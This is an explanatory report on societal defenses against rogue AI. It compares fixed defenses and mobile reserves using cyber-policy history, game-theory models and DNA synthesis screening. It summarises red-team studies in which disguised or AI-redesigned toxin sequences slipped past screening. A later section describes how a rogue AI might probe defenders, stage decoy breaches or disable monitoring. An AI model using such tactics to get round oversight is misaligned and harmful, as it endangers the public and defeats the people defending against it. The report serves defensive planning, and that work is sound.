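# Societal defenses against rogue AI: fixed lines or mobile reserves?

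## The question and the military terms behind it

Societal defenses against rogue AI are protections outside an AI system and its developer that still work after both have failed. Examples include screening of DNA synthesis orders for dangerous sequences, limits on who can obtain large numbers of AI chips, software with fewer exploitable flaws, and teams that respond to cyberattacks. Most work on AI safety tries to prevent those failures in the first place. Developers train a system to refuse harmful requests, test it before release and monitor how people use it.

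A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and outside their control. A person who uses an obedient AI system to do harm is a misuser. The distinction matters for defense because police can arrest a misuser, and the prospect of arrest deters some people. But many physical protections, such as air filters that remove viruses from a room, work the same way in both cases.

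The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, treats measures of this kind as a further layer behind developers' own safeguards. Its examples include DNA synthesis screening and protocols for responding to cyberattacks, and it describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Anyone deciding which of them to pay for therefore has little direct evidence, so people also use comparisons, including one from military history. Are these measures like fixed fortifications, which a capable attacker can go around, or like mobile reserves, which a commander can send wherever a breach occurs?

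### Lines, routes and reserves

A route is a way to do large-scale harm or gain power, such as releasing a pathogen, attacking the computers that run a power grid, or manipulating officials. Its military counterpart is an axis of attack.

A fixed line is a defense set up in advance at a known point, and it acts only on attacks that pass through that point. The DNA company's check is a fixed line because it covers every order placed with that company and none placed elsewhere. An attacker can break through the line by defeating it at that point, for instance by disguising a dangerous order so that the check misses it. An attacker can also bypass the line by reaching the goal without passing the defended point, perhaps by buying from a company that runs no checks. Bypass became the standard criticism of fixed defenses after 1940, when German armies largely went around the Maginot Line, the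 French fortifications along the German border.

A mobile reserve is capacity that a defender keeps uncommitted and sends to a breach once someone has found it. A fire brigade is a civilian example, since it guards no particular building and drives to whichever one is burning. A defender with a reserve does not have to predict the attacker's route, but someone has to notice the breach, decide what to do and act before the damage becomes irreversible.

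### Lynn's "Maginot Line of firewalls"

Computer security specialists took up the comparison early. In March 1999, Rick Forno published "The Maginot Line of Information Security", an essay about firewalls (filters between a private network and the outside world) and similar products. In a passage reproduced in CTOvision's *The Maginot Line of Information Systems Security*, he wrote that for a clever attacker such products are "just obstacles to be either broken or side-slipped". Those two options correspond to breakthrough and bypass.

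The comparison reached a wider public through William J. Lynn III, the US deputy secretary of defense. In January 2010 he oversaw a Pentagon simulation of a cyberattack on power grids, communications and financial networks. According to Star-Bulletin's *In digital combat, U.S. finds no easy deterrent* (2010), a reprint of a New York Times report, nobody could identify the country behind the attack, and the commanders noted that they lacked the legal authority to respond. Lynn said afterwards that the country could not retreat behind "a Maginot Line of firewalls" and that defenders had to "keep maneuvering".

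Lynn (2010) gave his reasons that autumn in *Defending a New Domain*. He argued that attackers have the upper hand in computer networks because the internet's designers cared more about openness and easy growth than about security, and that a dozen determined programmers who find one flaw can threaten a global military supply system. In a talk about the article, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs LIVE*, he said that the most sophisticated commercial defense software has 5 to 10 million lines of code, while an average piece of malicious software has about 175. Lines of code are a crude measure of effort, but his argument about coverage does not depend on them. Defenders have to protect "every portal", as DVIDS's *Lynn Details Threats to U.S., NATO Cybersecurity* quotes him, while an attacker needs only one failure.

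Lynn concluded that network defense resembles maneuver warfare, in which speed and agility count most. The system he described has three overlapping parts:

- ordinary hygiene, meaning up-to-date software and firewalls;
- sensors that detect and map intrusions;
- what he called active defense.

Lynn told the Council on Foreign Relations that hygiene and perimeter monitoring would deal with perhaps 80 percent of attacks, though he stressed that this was a very rough estimate. Active defense was for the rest. The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, had built systems that scan traffic where military networks meet the open internet and automatically block malicious code, using warnings from intelligence. Other tools hunt inside the network for whatever gets through. These systems act so fast that officials must set most of the rules of engagement in advance, and Lynn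 admitted that writing such rules had been "exceedingly difficult".

By the definitions above, this system is only partly mobile. The scanners are a fixed line because they stand at a known boundary and act on the traffic that crosses it, though their operators can update them quickly. The hunting inside the network is much closer to a reserve. Lynn's opening example shows why it was needed. In 2008 somebody put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the code spread through classified and unclassified systems. It did not come in over the open internet, so a scanner at that boundary would not have encountered it.

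Other writers described further ways to bypass fixed cyber defenses. In late 2010, Gady's *The Cyber Fortress Mentality* pointed to hardware that arrives from the factory with malicious code already inside, and so breaches any "Cyber Maginot Line" before a hacker touches a server. He proposed preventing attacks through cooperation among the major powers, including Russia and China, rather than relying on walls or maneuver. The Cipher Brief's *Fighting the Wrong Enemy aka the Stalemate in Cybersecurity* applied the phrase to a different kind of bypass. Defenders had concentrated on destructive attacks against critical infrastructure, and hostile states turned to espionage, crime and political coercion, which did not provoke a damaging American response. Better protection of entry points does not address this second bypass, because the attacker chooses a different kind of harm rather than a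 different way in.

### Whether anything maneuvers in a network

The sharpest objection to Lynn came in February 2010, in response to the newspaper remark and months before the article. *Bad Metaphors Are Dump Trucks Full of Slime Mold*, a post on Foreign Policy Blogs, asked, "How does one maneuver in a virtual world?" It argued that a network is a fixed block of internet addresses on machines in server-room racks, with no ground to give up and no flank to turn. If network defense resembles anything military, it said, it resembles a fortress, and a good fortress has several rings, like the triple walls of Theodosius, with plenty of monitoring between them.

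The two sides agreed more than the tone suggests. The blog's author agreed that firewalls are necessary but not sufficient, and Lynn wanted layered defenses and internal monitoring too. They disagreed about whether the word "maneuver" describes anything that defenders do.

The objection is right that no defending force can march to a better position. *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security* (Betz and Stevens 2013) gives a partial answer: people made cyberspace and can change its geography by switching hardware off or rewriting software. The paper also cites the security scholar Martin Libicki's remark that "there is no forced entry in cyberspace", meaning that a destructive message gets in only across pathways that permit it. A defender who finds the pathway can close it, which a general could not do with a valley. So a network does have something like a mobile reserve, if the term refers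 to the people and programs that respond. They can shift their attention and repairs to where they are needed and decide which machines to disconnect.

Still, Betz and Stevens consider the military analogy "imperfect and somewhat misleading" even where it helps, partly because it encourages groupthink and leaves less room for solving problems together. If every intrusion uses a pathway that somebody left open, the difference between breaking through a line and going around it is also much less clear in software than on a map.

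### The same choice in AI policy

AI policy researchers came to a similar question from a different starting point. Most proposals for managing AI risk concern which systems developers build and who gets to use them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more groups can build a system with a given capability, and it gets harder to control who builds or uses it. Bernardi and colleagues therefore ask how society can reduce harm without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. They call this adaptation, and compare it to building flood defenses as well as cutting carbon emissions. The policy researcher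 Helen Toner calls the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability the adaptation buffer.

Their framework follows a chain of events in which somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation can interrupt the last three steps, and the paper names each kind of interruption. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message tailored to one recipient to get into a company's systems.

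- **Avoidance** makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. The company makes its employees' names and contact details difficult to obtain, so the criminal has less to write a convincing message with.
- **Defence** accepts that the messages will come and tries to stop them from succeeding. The company trains its staff to recognize them.
- **Remedy** accepts that the criminal got in and limits what follows. The company has stored some false and misleading documents on its servers, so the stolen files are worth less to whoever buys them.

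Bernardi and colleagues say they offer their examples to prompt ideas and make no claim about the merits of particular measures. Most of the examples concern misusers, but the authors note that when people lose control of an AI system there may be no "user" at all, and that "operation" would be a more general word. This matters for avoidance, which in their account works either by denying an attacker some resource or by threatening punishment. Denying resources works against a rogue AI as it does against a misuser, but it is much less clear whether punishment could deter an AI system.

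Some writers on AI risk put their hopes in preparation and others in response. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post, discusses a RAND paper's hypothesis that people can build practical safeguards even against a superintelligent agent. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, asks what happens if the defenders have powerful AI too. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, another forum post, raises the possibility that the defending systems would have to be smart and unrestricted enough to match the rogue one, which would mean giving them considerable power.

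### Two questions in one

The choice between fixed and mobile defenses combines two questions, one about breadth (whether a defense covers one route or many) and one about timing (whether it acts before or after a breach). The Maginot Line was narrow and acted before a breach, while a mobile reserve is broad and acts after one. Because they differ on both counts, comparing them makes it easy to assume that breadth and timing always go together.

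Clean indoor air, from ventilation, filters or germicidal light, is always on, like a wall, yet it works against any airborne pathogen, including one that nobody has foreseen. This is called broad passive protection. A defense held in reserve can also be narrow. A stockpile of smallpox vaccine is used after an outbreak has begun, and it protects against little besides smallpox and its close relatives.

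A breach can be defined as what Bernardi and colleagues call the "initial harm", the first success in the attacker's plan. For a cyberattack that is when an intruder gets inside, and for a pathogen it is the first infection. A defense's timing depends on when it acts, which can be long after it was installed. The company in the phishing example has to plant its false documents before the theft, but they take effect only afterwards.

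Breadth depends on how finely one counts routes. A team that can respond to any intrusion covers one route if "cyberattack" counts as a single route, but thousands if every way into a network counts separately. The forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* separates defenses specific to a domain, such as cybersecurity or biosecurity, from measures that cut across domains, and the table below uses the same distinction.

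| Defense | What it does | One route or many? | Before or after a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Checks orders for made-to-order DNA | One: pathogens made from purchased DNA | Before |
| Controls on computing power | Limit who can obtain or use many AI chips | Many, across domains: any plan that needs a large supply of chips | Before |
| Hardened software | Removes flaws or makes them harder to exploit | Many, within cyberattack, but only for the systems hardened | Before |
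| Clean indoor air | Removes or inactivates airborne pathogens | Many, within airborne disease | Before, and still at work during an outbreak |
| AI-assisted patching and incident response | Finds and repairs flaws, expels intruders | Many, within cyberattack | Mostly after |
| Rapid vaccine development | Produces a vaccine for a newly identified pathogen | Many, within infectious disease, one vaccine at a time | After |

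This classification is provisional, and some placements are uncertain. A patch that arrives before anyone has exploited the flaw is hardening, but the same patch a week later may be part of the response to an intrusion. Controls on computing power are listed under "before" because they keep chips out of the wrong hands, but an authority that could also cut off the computing power a rogue AI already has would be acting after the breach. Rapid vaccine development counts as a reserve only if the laboratories, factories and trial procedures already exist when the pathogen appears.

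## When a reserve beats a wall: the attacker's choice of target

A defender who relies on walls has to place them before the attack, and an attacker who can see them then chooses a route. Since the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, engineers, economists and political scientists have used game theory, the mathematics of choices in which each side's best move depends on the other's, to work out what the defender should do. *Optimal Allocation of Resources for Defense of Simple Series and Parallel Systems* (Bier and Abhichandani, 2012) explains that ordinary risk analysis is not enough here, because the defender needs the best defense against the best attack. Unlike a river, an attacker may respond to a defense by moving to another target.

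The attackers in this literature are mostly terrorist groups. The results apply to a rogue AI to the extent that it can observe defenses and choose among routes of attack.

### An attacker who sees the walls

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models the simplest case, which has two sites. The defender first spends money on each site, and more spending lowers the chance that an attack there succeeds. The attacker observes the result and attacks the site where value multiplied by the chance of success is higher. The defender does not know exactly how much the attacker values each site and has to work from probabilities.

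Suppose a success is worth 10 to the attacker at either site and attacks succeed half the time, so the attacker expects 5 from each. If the defender halves the chance of success at one site, the attacker expects 2.5 there and still 5 at the other. The attacker then chooses the other site and succeeds as often as before. If the defender cares more about that site, the spending has left the defender worse off. Bier concludes that a site can be "too secure", and that a defender who cannot improve a weak site may do better to throw money away than to spend it on a strong one.

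She imagines an expensive technology that makes buildings of more than 100 stories invulnerable. If terrorists respond by attacking buildings of 99 stories, the technology protects the owners of the tallest buildings but makes society hardly any safer. She raises the same worry about a US program that screened containers at the foreign ports that shipped 80 percent of the containers entering the country. The program might help a great deal if attackers kept using the same ports, but not at all if they could switch to the ports that shipped the other 20 percent.

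Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proves that a defender facing such an attacker should make the attacker's best available option as poor as possible. This means spending on the most attractive site until it is no more attractive than the next one, then on both together, and so on until the money runs out.

Protecting individual sites works badly when there are many of them. If a hundred sites seem equally likely to be attacked, each has a 1 percent chance of being the target, but the cost of protecting each stays the same. Bier finds that as the number of sites grows, the best plan is eventually to protect none of them. She calls defending large numbers of individual assets "a hopeless task" and leaves the defender two options: concentrate on the few sites an attacker is most likely to choose, or make attacks in general more costly. On his blog, the security writer Bruce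 Schneier (2008) recommended a paper with a similar argument, that protection makes sense only if it can cover an entire class of targets and the loss of one would have very large consequences.

Bier models what an attacker stands to lose by attacking, such as resources, foreign aid or safety from retaliation. The attacker strikes only if the best target is worth more than that loss. Better intelligence raises the loss because it lets police intercept more plots. Fear of punishment may do little to deter a rogue AI, so the defender would have to rely on making attacks use up more resources or fail more often.

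The problem is worse when each site has its own owner. Each owner gains by pushing the attacker toward another site, so together they spend more than a single defender would and get a worse result. Bier notes that computer security often has the opposite problem. One firm's protection also keeps viruses from spreading to others, so firms can spend too little because they rely on one another's defenses.

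### Spending that covers every site

Robert Powell, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked how the answer changes if some spending protects everything at once. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, treats four settings:

- The sites are independent, so money spent on one does nothing for the others.
- The defender can also spend on border defense, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed.
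- The threat is partly natural, as with disease, which may come from an attack or from an ordinary outbreak.
- The defender is unsure which targets the attacker prefers.

If an attack has to get past a border shared by all sites and then a site's own wall, its chance of success is the chance that the border fails multiplied by the chance that the wall fails. A unit of effort at the border lowers that product for every site, whereas a unit divided among ten walls gives each wall only a tenth of a unit. If the ten sites are equally attractive to the attacker, the border is the better choice as long as a unit there does more than a tenth of what a unit concentrated on one wall would do.

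A border is still a fixed line, and an attacker who is already inside the country has bypassed it. Intelligence and counterterrorist operations are closer to a reserve, since their staff can turn to whichever plot they find. All of these protect many targets, so Powell's setting is an argument for broad defenses, whether they act before or after a breach.

Natural threats are another reason for broad defenses. A natural outbreak does not react to the defender's plans, so a protection against both natural and deliberate disease, such as clean indoor air, keeps part of its value even if every attacker avoids it.

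Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, compare spending on hardening individual targets with spending on "overarching" protections, which are border security, public health, emergency response and intelligence. These protections include reserves as well as lines. Haphuriwat and Bier applied their model to critical assets in Wisconsin and found that its best allocation was in some cases substantially better than the state's historical one. They calculated that improvement under the model's own assumptions, and no attack has tested it.

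Another group of papers studies systems in which the defender must protect every component, because losing any one brings down the whole. Engineers call this a series system, and it is a fair description of a society that must not lose on any route. *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* (Azaiez and Bier, 2004) models an attacker who tries one component after another until an attack succeeds. Each attack on a component has a fixed chance of success, and the defender spends money to raise the cost of attacking. The attacker's cheapest order starts with the component that has the lowest ratio of cost to chance of success, which is the average cost of a success there. The defender tries to make the whole campaign as expensive as possible.

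If two components each cost 10 to attack, and attacks succeed half the time on one and a quarter of the time on the other, a success costs the attacker an average of 20 at the weaker component and 40 at the stronger. If each unit of the defender's money adds one unit to the cost of an attack, the best plan is to spend the first 10 units on the weaker component, which raises its cost per success to 40. After that, the defender should spend two units on the weaker component for every one on the stronger, so that their costs per success rise together. When many components have the same cost per success, the defender has to strengthen all of them to raise the attacker's lowest cost per success.

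This is why shared protection becomes more worthwhile, relative to protecting components individually, as a system grows. *Combined Series and Parallel Systems Subject to Individual Versus Overarching Defense* models a contest in which both sides can spend effort on individual components and on an outer layer that protects them all. In a series system, the ratio of individual to overarching effort falls as the number of components rises.

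Azaiez and Bier also treat the reverse case, in which an attacker has to defeat every component, such as several layers of defense around one target. They find that if all the layers cost the same to attack, the defender should strengthen the strongest one first. Trying the hardest layer first saves money, because a failure there ends the attempt before the attacker spends anything on the others. A wall with a reserve behind it is also layered, but the attacker has to face the wall first, so the advice does not transfer directly.

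The model fits software badly, as Azaiez and Bier acknowledge. Some computer attacks cost almost nothing and are within the means of "enterprising teenagers", so it makes little sense to defend by making attacks more expensive. Defensive spending has to reduce their chance of success instead, and the numerical example below assumes that it does.

### Evidence that attackers switch

The theory depends on attackers who notice defenses and change their plans. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, open with a line from the US commission on the September 11 attacks: "the terrorists analyze defenses". In their model, attackers can also change how hard they try. More defense may lead an attacker to give up because an attack has become less worthwhile, or to try harder to make up for the lower chance of success.

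The best-known evidence concerns airports. Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State*, summarize studies by the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, who found that terrorists shifted from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping after airports installed metal detectors. This is called the substitution effect. A later study by Brandt and Sandler found that terrorists also switched targets, attacking businesses and private individuals more often as governments got better at defending official and military sites.

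These studies compare patterns of attacks over time, and other things changed in the same years, so they cannot show exactly how much of the shift each measure caused. A measure can be worthwhile even if attackers respond by switching to another kind of attack. A kidnapping usually puts fewer people in danger than a hijacked airliner, so metal detectors may have been worth buying even if every would-be hijacker became a kidnapper. Bier argues more generally that occasional small attacks can be a sign that a defensive strategy is working. The danger is that attackers will switch to something harder to carry out but more lethal.

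*Breaching the Fortress Wall* (RAND, 2007) uses case studies of Palestinian armed groups, Jemaah Islamiyah in Southeast Asia, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and the Provisional IRA in the United Kingdom to examine how attackers adapt. The groups responded in four basic ways when governments deployed surveillance, barriers, weapon detectors and similar technology.

- **Changing how they operate.** When Sri Lankan security forces began to profile suicide bombers, the Tamil Tigers used people who did not fit the profile.
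- **Changing their own technology.** Groups modified their weapons or communications, or replaced them with others that the defense did not affect.
- **Avoiding the defense.** Groups moved their attacks to an area where the technology did not operate.
- **Attacking the defense.** Groups tried to destroy or damage the equipment itself.

An attacker bypasses a fixed line only by avoiding it. The Tamil Tigers' new recruits still walked up to the checkpoint, where the guards failed to recognize them, so they did not bypass it. The case is a reminder to planners that a fixed line's strength when it opens is a poor guide to its strength a few years later.

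RAND calls a fortress of static measures "a limiting strategy" and prefers a variety of measures that defenders can adjust and redeploy as weak points become known. It recommends testing a new technology against all four responses before building it, and keeping alternatives ready in case it stops working. It also warns that a group that adapts successfully may become more dangerous than before. But all four groups kept fighting for years against determined governments, so they are among the better adapters. Weaker groups that gave up when they met a wall would not appear in such a study.

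### Ten routes and twenty units

None of these papers covers how fast a reserve has to be to justify taking effort away from walls. The following example, devised for this report, uses invented numbers to give an idea of the answer.

A defender faces ten routes and has 20 units of effort. A wall of *b* units on a route fails with probability e^-b, where e is about 2.718. A one-unit wall therefore fails 36.8 percent of the time, and a two-unit wall 13.5 percent. The attacker sees the walls and picks one route.

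If the defender puts everything into walls, each route gets two units and the attack succeeds 13.5 percent of the time. If the defender instead puts 10 units into walls and holds 10 in reserve, each wall has one unit and fails 36.8 percent of the time. A reserve of *r* units that arrives in time fails with probability e^-r, which for 10 units is about 1 in 22,000, so the attack almost never succeeds unless the wall fails and the reserve is late. If the reserve arrives in time with probability *p*, the attack succeeds with probability of about 0.368 × (1 − *p*), which is less than 13.5 percent when *p* is more than about 63 percent.

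So an even split needs a reserve that arrives on time nearly two times in three. An even split is also a poor choice. A unit in reserve can defend any of the ten routes, while a unit spent on walls adds only a tenth of a unit to each, so the first few units in reserve provide most of the benefit. The table compares the even split with the best reserve size at each level of *p*.

| Chance that the reserve arrives in time | Attack succeeds: all 20 units in walls | Attack succeeds: 10 in walls, 10 in reserve | Best size of reserve | Attack succeeds: best reserve |
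|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13.5% | 25.8% | 1.3 units | 12.0% |
| 50% | 13.5% | 18.4% | 2.2 units | 9.4% |
| 70% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 3.0 units | 6.1% |
| 90% | 13.5% | 3.7% | 4.4 units | 2.3% |

Some reserve is worth having as soon as *p* exceeds 10 percent, because holding back one unit takes only a tenth of a unit from each of ten walls. But even if the reserve arrives in time nine times out of ten, more than three quarters of the effort belongs in walls. The 63 percent threshold applies to moving half of all effort into a reserve, and the threshold for a small reserve is much lower.

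A capable attacker might attack all ten routes at once. The all-walls defense would then lose 1.35 routes on average. With the even split, an average of 3.7 walls would fail, and the reserve would have to divide itself among the breaches. The even split would still lose fewer routes on average if the reserve arrived in time more than about 71 percent of the time. This threshold is only a little higher than for an attack on one route, because the reserve can still send about three units to each of three or four breaches, which is enough to hold more than nine times in ten.

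Now add an eleventh route that nobody foresaw, so it has no wall. The all-walls defense always fails there. The even split fails there only when the reserve is late, so on that route it does better if the reserve has any chance of arriving in time. How much this matters depends on how likely the attacker is to find such a route. If that chance is 10 percent, and the attacker otherwise chooses one of the ten known routes, the even split does better overall once the reserve's chance of arriving in time exceeds about 49 percent, down from 63 percent.

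These results assume that the same reserve works equally well on every route, which favors reserves. A team that expels intruders from computer networks cannot stop a disease outbreak. If the ten routes fall into two groups of five that need separate reserves, a small reserve becomes worthwhile at 20 percent instead of 10, and neither reserve protects an unforeseen route outside both groups.

### Response time and time to harm

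The probability *p* is the probability that response time is shorter than time to harm, both of which vary from one attack to the next. Response time is the total time it takes to detect an attack, decide what to do and act. Time to harm runs from the breach until the damage can no longer be undone.

All three parts of the response matter. A faster repair tool would not have helped the commanders in the Pentagon's 2010 exercise, because they lacked the authority to use it. When one part takes days and the others take minutes, only the slow part is worth speeding up.

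Suppose the response time and the time to harm vary independently and follow exponential distributions, in which short times are common and a few are very long. Then *p* equals the average time to harm divided by the sum of the two averages, so a response that is as fast as the harm on average succeeds only half the time. A reserve that takes 24 hours on average would meet the 63 percent test if harm took about 41 hours on average. A small reserve with the same average response time would meet the 10 percent test if harm took about 2.7 hours on average. Real times may follow some other distribution, and an attacker who hides well will lengthen the detection stage in particular.

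An attacker can also choose the weakest target when the defense is a reserve. If the reserve is usually quick on nine routes and slow on one, an attacker who knows this will use the slow one. Suppose each wall has one unit. If the reserve arrives in time 90 percent of the time on the nine quick routes, an attack on any of them succeeds about 4 percent of the time. If it arrives in time only 20 percent of the time on the tenth, an attack there succeeds 29 percent of the time. The relevant *p*, the chance that the reserve arrives in time, is therefore the one on the route the attacker would choose. It may be far below the average across network intrusions, outbreaks and escaped AI systems.

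### What the example leaves out

Some breaches cannot be reversed, such as the spread of a dangerous pathogen design across the internet. On these routes the time to harm is close to zero, so a reserve cannot arrive in time and defenders have to rely on the wall.

Suppose a breach is irreversible on one of the ten routes, and the reserve has a 70 percent chance of arriving in time on each of the other nine. The best plan puts about 2.7 units into the wall on the irreversible route, about 1.6 units into each of the other walls and about 3 units into the reserve. The attack then succeeds 6.8 percent of the time on whichever route the attacker picks, compared with 6.1 percent if every breach were reversible and 13.5 percent with walls alone. The reserve reduces the effort needed for walls on routes where it can arrive in time, and some of the effort saved should go into stronger walls where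 it cannot.

The example also treats failures as independent, as Azaiez and Bier do. Real defenses often share parts, so an attacker who finds a flaw in widely used software may break many walls in one day. Independence also matters when the attacker tries all ten routes and losing even one would be a disaster. Walls alone hold all ten only 23 percent of the time. If the reserve is either on time everywhere or late everywhere, the even split does better when the reserve is on time more than about 31 percent of the time. If its delays at different breaches are independent, it must be on time more than about 67 percent of the time. The reserve is therefore easier to justify when its delays have a common cause, such as slow authorization, than when they have separate causes.

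The example also treats each attack as a single attempt and assumes the attacker learns nothing from a failure. Azaiez and Bier note that their model omits "probing" attacks, which are meant partly to gather information. An attacker who probes could find out how long the defenders take to respond and which alarms they ignore. It could also stage a small breach to draw the reserve away. Or it could attack the reserve itself, the fourth response in RAND's study, by disabling the monitoring that responders use to decide where to go.

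Defenders can choose what to reveal. In Bier's basic model, the defender does better by announcing defenses than by hiding them, since a visible wall around the most valuable site steers the attacker toward a less damaging target. Bier adds that secrecy may be better when a defender cannot divide its protection into small amounts. Governments keep quiet about which flights carry air marshals because they cannot put one on every flight. A reserve has a similar advantage, because an attacker may know its size but has no fixed position to plan around. That advantage shrinks if the attacker can measure the reserve's response time.

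## DNA synthesis screening

Researchers can buy custom DNA by sending a company its sequence, the order of the chemical units called nucleotides along the strand. The company then builds the molecule and ships it. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the same technology could supply the parts of a dangerous virus. In the mid-2000s private firms developed software to check orders, and in 2010 the US government issued its first guidance, as a voluntary "best practice" (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

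An AI system can copy or design a DNA sequence on a computer, but a person or machine still has to make the molecule. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* therefore calls DNA providers one of the few chokepoints between digital biological knowledge and actual biological capability, and screening is a fixed line of defense there.

### From order to shipment

A provider that screens goes through four steps:

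1. The customer submits a sequence along with a name, an institution and a delivery address.
2. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A stretch that matches is called a sequence of concern.
3. The company checks that the customer is who they claim to be.
4. If the software flags the order, a member of staff looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use, and then decides whether to ship, delay or refuse.

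In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes as an executive of a DNA provider. Many such companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body with a common screening protocol. He says the protocol is useful but "largely an honor system", because members only ask one another to comply. Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a company that skips it may win the customer.

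Most screening software checks whether a sequence resembles one already on a list, so it works better against known threats than against sequences that someone has deliberately changed.

### Two tests from October 2023

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested the whole screening process, including the people in it. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that his team, with the FBI's approval, had ordered DNA encoding fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 had shipped it. The virus killed more than 50 million people, and federal researchers published its genome in 2005. The team also obtained the genetic material for ricin, a plant toxin. The University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) quotes the team's conclusion that nearly all screening practices in October 2023 "failed to reject lightly disguised orders".

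The test measured access to materials. It did not show that a buyer could turn them into a working virus, although Esvelt estimates that thousands of people have the skill. He also told the senators that the 1918 virus might not cause a pandemic today. Still, Esvelt points out in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that his lab succeeded even with companies that check their orders.

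The other test involved only the software. AI protein design tools can change much of a protein's sequence while keeping its predicted shape much the same. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, used such tools with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker to design altered versions of ricin. They sent the sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all of the potentially harmful ones passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. A biosecurity official at the National Security Council then advised them not to distribute their paper.

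The team instead worked with the companies on a repair. The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science*. By then the team had generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, thousands of which had slipped past the original software, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. After the update, the tools caught 97 percent of the variants that the team judged most dangerous, the trade publication GlobalSpec reports. That figure is not directly comparable with the "virtually all" that passed at first, because those were versions of a single toxin.

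WBHM describes the fix as quick. The first test took place around October 2023 and the paper appeared on October 2, 2025, so finding the flaw, writing the update and testing it took at most about two years.

Nobody made the redesigned proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been toxic. A later laboratory study on harmless proteins suggested that the design tools it tested may be unable to change a protein enough for updated screening software to miss it while keeping the protein working.

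### Redesigned and in pieces

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), much of the same team, studied redesigned proteins and fragmented orders together. They cut 5,505 sequences of concern, including both AI-redesigned proteins and natural originals, into about 700,000 fragments of various lengths. They did the same with 1,036 harmless sequences and ran everything through the four updated tools.

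Each tool's score was its Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and falls with both missed threats and false alarms. A tool that labels everything correctly scores 1. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sequences, a tool that correctly labels 90 percent of each scores 0.8, and one that correctly labels 75 percent of each scores 0.5. On short fragments, the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8.

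Two of the four tools performed well without further changes. The third missed many fragments, and the fourth raised too many false alarms, each of which a person has to review. Newer versions of the last two did better.

These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence about overall detection than they may seem. The team used only sequences that at least three of the four tools had already flagged when whole, so the experiment shows how much detection falls when someone splits up an order. Several team members also work for firms that make the software or sell DNA. The team acknowledges that the current software "will be rendered ineffective" if AI tools learn to design working proteins with minimal similarity to natural ones.

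### Who has to screen

For years, US policy relied on voluntary guidance. In 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a framework under which institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from providers that screen orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* lists the framework's first stage as due in April 2025 and a stricter one in October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

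The replacement, a memorandum known as NSTM-6, came on November 5, 2026, 15 months after that deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, sets out its main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory) only from certified suppliers.
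- Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They also have to check who their customers are, report any order that the software flags, and store their records for eight years or longer.
- NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test screening tools and suppliers with simulated attacks.
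- Violators can lose their funding at once and become ineligible for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Because it is an executive policy, a later administration can change it. It does not cover researchers without federal funding, who carry out an estimated 25 percent of human pathogen research in the United States. A supplier that sells only to these researchers has no duty to screen.

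Congress could close that gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* summarizes S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two. Neither had become law when NTI's article appeared on November 12, 2026.

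UK government guidance published in October 2024 asks providers to screen but does not require them to. In its proposed *European Biotech Act* (December 16, 2025), the European Commission says that "divergent or absent national rules" on screening products such as the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens raise companies' costs and weaken prevention. According to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, the proposal would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesizers. It will not become law until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopt it.

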